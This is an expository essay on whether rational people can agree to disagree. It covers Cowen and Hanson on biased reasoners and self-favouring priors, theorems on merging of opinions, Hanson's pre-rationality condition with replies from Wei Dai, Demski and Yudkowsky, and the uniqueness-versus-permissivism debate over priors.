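Cowen and Hanson argue that people with many biases could still reach agreement if each had a "rational core". They compare a person to a company with many irrational employees and a perfectly rational chief executive, who treats what the employees say as data and makes all the company's official statements. If the sales team forecasts 1,000 orders, and such forecasts are usually 25% too high, she announces 800. She will often be wrong, because the team may have been accurate this time, but her statement is still rational given what she knows. Two such companies with a common prior couldn't agree to disagree.

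Similarly, if Ann and Bob each have some part of the mind that can correct for biases in the rest, their biased judgments are another kind of imperfect evidence, like readings from a thermometer that are always two degrees too high. The theorem then applies to their corrected estimates.

Cowen and Hanson also note that an estimate depends on a person's assumptions, style of analysis and recent thoughts, as well as on evidence. They argue that someone who doesn't know which way of thinking is most reliable should average the estimates from several, and another person's opinion conveniently provides one. Suppose Ann's and Bob's estimates are each typically wrong by 40 beans, and their errors are unrelated. The average of the two will typically be wrong by only about 28 beans, so Ann has a reason to listen to Bob even if he has seen nothing that she hasn't.

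This assumes that Ann and Bob agree on how reliable each of them is. Ann may accept that everyone is biased and still think Bob is much more biased than she is, while he thinks the opposite. Each then corrects their own estimate a little and the other's a lot, and they still disagree.

Cowen and Hanson answer that the question of who is more reliable is also a factual one. If Ann has evidence that she reasons better than Bob, he may have evidence too, and they should combine it as they would on any other question. A lasting disagreement about who is more reliable "should be no less problematic" than the original one.

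The answer works if Ann and Bob both have a perfectly rational core and share a prior about how biases are distributed. If the part of Ann's mind that makes the corrections also has limited ability, it is also a Bayesian wannabe, and Hanson's result allows a dispute about whose errors are larger. If Ann and Bob start with different opinions of their own abilities, they don't have a common prior. Cowen and Hanson think this is the usual case. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors considered themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and they trace most disagreement to priors that favor each person's own reasoning over other people's.

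A long track record could settle some of these disputes. Suppose Bob guesses the number of beans in many jars. His guesses are 10 beans too low on average, but they typically miss by 50 beans more or less than that. Over 25 jars, luck alone would typically shift his average error by 10 beans, so Ann couldn't tell whether he was biased or unlucky. Over 400 jars, luck would typically shift it by only 2.5 beans, and the bias would be clear. People who argue about politics or religion seldom have that many settled cases to judge by.

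## Whether different priors can be rational (from 2004)

A track record is evidence that both sides can see, and shared evidence can also bring their views closer when neither has made a mistake and they disagree only because they started from different priors.

Suppose Ann and Bob watch somebody toss a coin that may be biased. Ann starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, while Bob expects the coin to favour heads strongly. Statisticians would write Ann's prior as Beta(1, 1) and Bob's as Beta(10, 1). Someone who starts from Beta(a, b) and has seen h heads in n tosses gives the next toss this probability of landing heads:

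(a + h) / (a + b + n)

| Tosses so far | Ann's probability of heads | Bob's probability of heads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.409 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.143 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.721 | 0.025 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.003 |

After ten tosses, Ann says 0.67 and Bob says 0.81. Talking won't bring them closer if they know each other's priors, because they have seen the same tosses. After a thousand tosses, the gap is too small to matter for most purposes. A stronger prior takes more tosses to outweigh. If Bob had started from Beta(1000, 1), he would still say 0.85 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

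### When shared evidence removes the difference

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. As Miller and Sanchirico (1996) summarize it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, two people who watch the same sequence of events will come to agree about its future if their priors agree on which events are possible. Eventually the two give nearly the same probability to every event in the rest of the sequence, including events that depend on infinitely many tosses.

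The condition can hold in only one direction. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* treats this case separately. Suppose Ann still treats every bias as equally likely, and Bob now does the same, except that he sets aside a 1% chance that the coin is exactly fair. Ann spreads her probability over infinitely many biases, so she gives any exact bias a probability of zero. Bob therefore allows for everything that Ann considers possible, but not vice versa. Ann is certain that they will converge. Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that they won't, because if the coin is exactly fair, he will become nearly certain of it while she continues to give it no chance.

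Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version for two forecasters who keep issuing probabilities for the whole infinite future. Either their forecasts converge or events discredit at least one forecaster. Roughly, events discredit a forecaster if a gambler betting at the forecaster's odds could grow rich without limit and never go into debt. For example, suppose Bob is so sure that the coin is fair that he gives heads a probability of 1/2 before every toss, and 70 of the first 100 tosses land heads. A gambler who staked 40% of her money on heads each time, at even odds, would have turned $1 into about $3,700.

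Bayesians often cite such results when critics complain that personal priors are arbitrary. But the results don't show how long convergence takes, and the same evidence can move people's beliefs further apart in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, gives an example in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Two people both start out giving red a probability of 1/2 on a draw from an urn, and then see three red balls and six white ones drawn. The first, who started out treating every fixed proportion of red as equally likely, now gives red a probability of 4/11 on the next draw. The second, who was sure that the urn began with ten balls of each colour and that nobody puts balls back, gives it 7/11.

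A deeper problem is that people may disagree about what the evidence means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz write in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006) that economists most often justify assuming similar priors by saying that enough shared experience will remove disagreements. They found that this justification depends on people being certain how to interpret what they observe. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016), they proved that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about interpretation can leave a large disagreement after infinitely many observations.

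In a simple example, Ann and Bob read an endless series of reports, each positive or negative, on whether a drug works. Both start with a probability of 1/2 that it does. Ann is 99% sure that 70% of the reports will be positive if the drug works and 30% if it doesn't. Bob is 99% sure that the figures are 71% and 29%. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility of having misunderstood the reports altogether, in which case every whole percentage of positive reports is equally likely whether or not the drug works.

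Suppose 70% of the reports turn out to be positive. Ann becomes practically certain that the drug works, because this is what she expected from a drug that does. Once Bob has read enough reports to tell 70% from 71%, he concludes that he misunderstood them, so he learns nothing about the drug from them and stays at 1/2. If he had been completely sure of his own figures, he would have agreed with Ann, since 70% is far closer to 71% than to 29%. His slight doubt prevents them from ever agreeing, and would do so even if it were one in a million. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, because the two agree about future reports and disagree about the drug, which the reports never settle.

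The example depends on Bob's doubt being unusual. Once he gives up 71%, he thinks 70% no more likely than 10%, whereas most people who expected 71% would not be surprised by 70%. The 2016 paper therefore also works out when a small uncertainty leaves a significant disagreement. Still, people who argue about politics often differ by much more than a percentage point over how much a newspaper report or an expert's opinion is worth, so we can't assume that more of the same reports will lead them to agree.

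### Priors that favour oneself

Cowen and Hanson ask which priors people treat as rational when they judge others, which avoids having to decide which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it comes mainly from people systematically breaking the standards they apply to everyone else. Someone can be dishonest in this sense while sincerely believing what they say.

They first argue that almost everyone must put some limit on priors, because if any prior is acceptable, so is nearly any belief. Even ordinary updating involves such a limit, because conditionalization requires yesterday's Ann and today's Ann to share a prior, and we can think of them as two different agents. If they had to share it because yesterday's Ann caused today's Ann to exist, then children would also have to share their parents' prior, and all of humanity would have to share the prior of our common ancestors.

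Most people don't go that far, and think people can rationally be born with different priors. But human DNA has far too little room for a separate opinion on every subject people later disagree about. Cowen and Hanson suggest DNA needs to store only one, the belief that one reasons better than other people. Mood, how a question is first presented, and whatever else is on a person's mind then produce an endless variety of opinions to disagree about.

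Suppose Ann and Bob often form opposite first impressions on yes-or-no questions, for reasons of this kind. One of them must be right each time. Ann's prior gives a 70% chance that it is her, and Bob's gives a 70% chance that it is him. After comparing notes, each still gives their own answer a 70% chance of being right. This will happen whenever their first impressions conflict, so a single difference between their priors is enough to make them disagree on many questions.

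Cowen and Hanson think people condemn self-favouring priors in others. People complain when a school administrator picks his own son for an award, when a judge hears a case in which she has an interest, or when a manager trusts his own judgement on an engineering problem over that of better-qualified subordinates. In one survey, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Critics usually accept that such people believe what they say, but object that they have too little reason to believe it.

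Cowen and Hanson connect this complaint to a principle they call indexical independence, under which the chance that John is right may depend on his education, experience and intelligence, but not on whether John is me. A self-favouring prior breaks this principle. With such a prior, John believes that he reasons better than Mary, and also that if he had been Mary, Mary would have been the better reasoner.

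People can break the principle without noticing. If Mary asks John why he thinks so highly of himself, he will probably mention a project that went well. A high opinion of oneself can also be useful. It makes salespeople more persuasive and may keep scientists working on projects that a more realistic person would abandon. Several academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, destroy their identity or risk paralysing self-doubt.

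They also estimate how many people are free of the problem. Suppose a fraction f of N people are honest truth-seekers who follow the theory of disagreement, and each person has C conversations long enough for two such people to recognize each other. The number of pairs who stop having dishonest disagreements should then be about

f² × C × N / 2

If two billion people each have 100 such conversations and one person in 10,000 is a truth-seeker, there would be 1,000 pairs of truth-seekers. If two million academics each have 1,000 conversations, there would be ten. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from possible cases in cults or among devoted fans, which have a more obvious explanation. They conclude that truth-seekers must be extremely rare or unable to recognize each other.

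This estimate is weak evidence, because nobody has searched for such pairs, and two people who have quietly stopped disagreeing wouldn't attract attention. The case for blaming priors is also incomplete, because a manager who remembers his successes and forgets his failures will look just like one with a self-favouring prior, though his mistake lies in how he handles evidence. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't depend on which explanation is right, since people disapprove of both faults in others. Cowen and Hanson also accept that the charge doesn't apply to anyone who openly embraces self-favouring priors and stops criticizing others for having them.

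### What a prior implies about its own origin

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for the stronger conclusion that different priors are usually irrational, even for someone who criticizes nobody. He starts from the fact that priors have causes. If you learned that your conviction that fleas sing came only from an experimenter altering your brain, you might well think it irrational to keep it. Hanson asks whether you should treat a belief that comes from the genes you happened to inherit any differently.

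Standard models can't represent this question, because nobody in them can be uncertain about who has which prior. Hanson therefore builds a larger model, in which a state also specifies which prior each person received. Ann's "pre-prior" is the set of probabilities she would assign to these states if she did not yet know which prior each person would receive. Bob's pre-prior may differ from hers.

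Hanson's "pre-rationality" condition connects the two levels. If q is Ann's pre-prior, then for any event E and any priors P and P′ that she and Bob might have received,

q(E | Ann has P and Bob has P′) = P(E)

In other words, if Ann starts from her pre-prior and learns who received which prior, she should end up with the prior she received. Bob's prior appears on the left side of the equation, but the right side does not depend on it. So once Ann has taken her own prior into account, she must think that Bob's gives her no further information about E.

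Now suppose that nature had switched their priors. The condition gives

q(E | Ann has P′ and Bob has P) = P′(E)

If Ann thinks E is equally likely in both cases, the left sides of the two equations are equal, so P(E) = P′(E). Someone who thinks a switch would have had nothing to do with E must therefore have the same prior for E as the other person.

Hanson applies this to siblings. Suppose Ann inherited a gene for optimism and her sister didn't. Ann's prior gives a new business a 0.7 chance of success, and her sister's gives it 0.3. Pre-rationality requires Ann to believe that if her sister had inherited the gene instead, the business would have had a 0.3 chance. But under Mendel's rules of inheritance, each sister has the same chance of getting the gene, and whether she gets it has nothing to do with whether the business succeeds. If Ann accepts these rules, her prior can't depend on the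 gene.

In the other main example, two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite, or closed and finite. Suppose Ann gives an open universe a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. Suppose also that, before learning who got which prior, each would have thought the actual assignment and the reverse equally likely. Pre-rationality then requires them to believe the following.

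| Assignment of priors | Chance of an open universe, according to Ann's pre-prior | Chance of an open universe, according to Bob's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ann has 0.8, Bob has 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ann has 0.2, Bob has 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

By Bayes' rule, Ann must believe that if the universe is open, she had an 80% chance of receiving the prior that favours an open universe. Bob must believe her chance was only 20%. Each thinks their own prior tends to match the truth and the other's doesn't, so they also disagree about how astronomers get their priors. Nothing in genetics supports either of them. Hanson thinks theories of how children copy beliefs from adults don't help much either. Some children may be better at picking up information from adults, but in the model that should count as a difference in information.

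Aumann simply asserted that people with the same information should have the same beliefs. The main strength of Hanson's argument is that it derives nearly the same conclusion from consistency within one person's beliefs, together with ordinary views about heredity. Its main weakness is that the condition also covers priors that nobody ever had.

### Replies to Hanson

Wei Dai, who discussed the argument in two LessWrong posts, imagines a robot whose programmer must give it a prior for a coin toss. The programmer tosses a different coin to choose between 0.6 and 0.4 for heads, and the robot gets 0.6. The robot knows all this and knows that the programmer's toss had no effect on the later one, so it thinks the chance of heads would be 0.6 even if it had received the other prior. Pre-rationality requires it to think the chance would be 0.4 in that case. The robot therefore fails the condition,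 though it breaks no law of probability.

It isn't clear how the robot should correct this. Hanson suggested online that someone in this position should adopt whatever prior their pre-prior supports, but the robot's pre-prior supports 0.6, which it already has. In *Reflections on prerationality*, Wei Dai suggests that the robot could consider a version of itself with a prior of 0.4. That version would be in the mirror-image position, so if the robot moved to 0.5, the other version would too, and only 0.5 treats them both alike. Wei Dai doubted whether this would work in less symmetrical cases.

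He also objects that pre-rationality makes sense only for something with a rational creator. The condition requires Ann to treat any prior she might have received, even one from a lunatic, as a good guide to the world. She isn't pre-rational if she thinks that being born in the seventeenth century would have made her believe in witches without making witches any more likely. Hanson replied that he was asking people only to take account of how they were created. He accepted that anyone who reasonably thinks a crazy programmer would have given them crazy beliefs fails his condition. He wanted only to stop sane people who regard each other as sane from using different priors as an excuse for disagreeing.

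Wei Dai's third objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to goals. If Ann should correct her inherited optimism because she might have inherited something else, perhaps she should also correct her inherited taste for adventure. Rational people would then all have the same goals, which he considers absurd. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they shouldn't change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the person who has them. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, provided we can tell which of a person's tendencies are beliefs and which are values.

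Abram Demski (2018), in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees with Hanson's intuition but doubts the formal argument. He thinks something is wrong with the robot's position, even if the robot lacks the means to escape it. He compares this robot to one whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. A sensible designer would make that second robot repair a belief when it finds evidence that a ray has hit the relevant memory cell. But Demski doesn't see why a condition on pre-priors should persuade anyone, because real people don't have pre-priors. Gul had made a similar complaint about priors. Demski would prefer a condition that uses only the beliefs a person actually has.

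Hanson responded that researchers can collect requirements of rationality one at a time, without first explaining how to satisfy all of them from any starting point. Demski thought this was fair for a new proposal, and compared it to John Nash's definition of equilibrium in games, which didn't explain how players would reach one. But he added that if nobody could ever explain how to become pre-rational, this would count against the idea.

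One natural method is to move towards the average of the priors that people might have received. In the discussion of Demski's post, a commenter asked why this should help. If everyone rolled a die at birth for each of many claims, and took a tenth of the number as their prior for that claim, the average would be 0.35, which has no more connection with the truth than any single roll. Demski answered that averaging at least removes the noise. He is right, but moving to 0.35 lowers the expected squared error by only about 0.03, whether a claim is true or false. If it is true, the remaining squared error is about 0.42.

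Yudkowsky raises the more general difficulty that a person can examine a prior only with the mind that already contains it. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he imagines beings who believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a prior that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, so they expect it to work next time. No argument could persuade a mind with no starting assumptions, so nobody can be obliged to justify everything from nothing. As Demski describes Yudkowsky's view, finding bias in the process that created your prior isn't enough reason to give up the prior.

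In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to particular beliefs. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are an unreliable source of ideas about chemistry, but experiments have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that its source no longer matters. Yudkowsky adds that when the evidence is less clear, people should consider where their ideas came from, and should be especially suspicious if everything they learned from a discredited source still seems right.

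This is a good answer to anyone who says that a flawed origin always makes a belief worthless, but a weaker answer to Hanson's example of the sisters. Yudkowsky also tells people to change any principle that fails their own examination, and Ann can see with the mind she has that her optimism came from a genetic lottery. The sisters also have no equivalent of the benzene experiments, because they disagree about a business that hasn't opened yet. Yudkowsky's reason for trusting the brain at all is that natural selection would have eliminated hopelessly bad reasoners. That supports the tendencies people share much better than it supports one sister's tendencies over the other's.

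### Can the same evidence support different opinions?

Philosophers ask a similar question without assuming that people have priors. They ask whether two people with exactly the same evidence can hold different opinions and both be fully rational. Defenders of the Uniqueness Thesis say they can't, while permissivists say they sometimes can.

In Lederman's Bayesian version of the thesis, there is one correct prior, and fully rational people get their probabilities by conditionalizing it on all their evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has proposed an "evidential prior" that measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It could serve as the correct prior, though Williamson doesn't claim that people's confidence must match it.

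The best argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes rational opinions depend on luck. Suppose two jurors have heard the same evidence and reasoned perfectly, but one gives guilt a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.6. If both opinions are rational, the verdict may depend on which juror the court happened to select. Cowen and Hanson say it would be disturbing if jurors' honest rational beliefs depended on personal characteristics unrelated to their information about the crime. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* argues that if you knew somebody had just used a brain probe to randomly change your prior, you would probably want to change it back. A permissivist may have to accept that the new prior is as rational as the old one.

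Permissivists can reply that the probe is objectionable because it changed your opinion without giving you any evidence. That explains why you should undo the change, but not why you should trust a prior that was just as arbitrary to begin with.

The best argument for permissivism is that nobody has been able to say what the one correct prior is. The obvious candidate treats all possibilities equally, but the result depends on how one lists them. Ann treated every bias of the coin as equally likely, and gave heads a probability of 0.67 after seeing seven heads in ten tosses. Someone who treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely will say 1/2 after those ten tosses, and even after 700 heads in 1,000.

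Permissivists can reject a prior that makes learning impossible, but that doesn't settle whether Ann's Beta(1, 1) is better than Beta(2, 2), which treats biases near 1/2 as somewhat more likely than extreme ones and gives 0.64 after the ten tosses. Someone who says 0.64 instead of 0.67 hardly seems to have made a mistake. Defenders of uniqueness can reply that a correct answer may exist even if nobody knows it, as in mathematics. But mathematicians usually agree on what would count as a proof, and there is no such agreement about priors.

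Scientists who still disagree about a theory after discussing it for decades seem to be further examples of rational disagreement. As Lederman's examples showed, their disagreement is compatible with uniqueness if they lack common knowledge of their prior or of how they update. A defender of uniqueness could also say that some of the scientists are irrational, but Lederman sets this answer aside because it is unclear who is rational if the people who try hardest to assess evidence aren't.

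On an intermediate view, evidence supports a range of probabilities, and a rational person should adopt the whole range. After ten tosses, for example, the right attitude to heads might be "between 0.64 and 0.81". Ann and Bob then don't have to choose between 0.64 and 0.67, but they still can't rationally adopt different ranges. Lederman notes that Aumann's theorem applies to each prior in a set, so if two people share a set of priors and their ranges are common knowledge, the ranges must be equal.

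Under permissivism, Ann may grant that Bob's 0.81 is as rational as her own 0.67 and still want to know which is more accurate. Ann calculates that adopting Bob's number would raise her expected squared error by about 0.02, and Bob calculates the same about adopting hers. Each can therefore defend keeping their own number, but only by relying on their own prior, which is in dispute.
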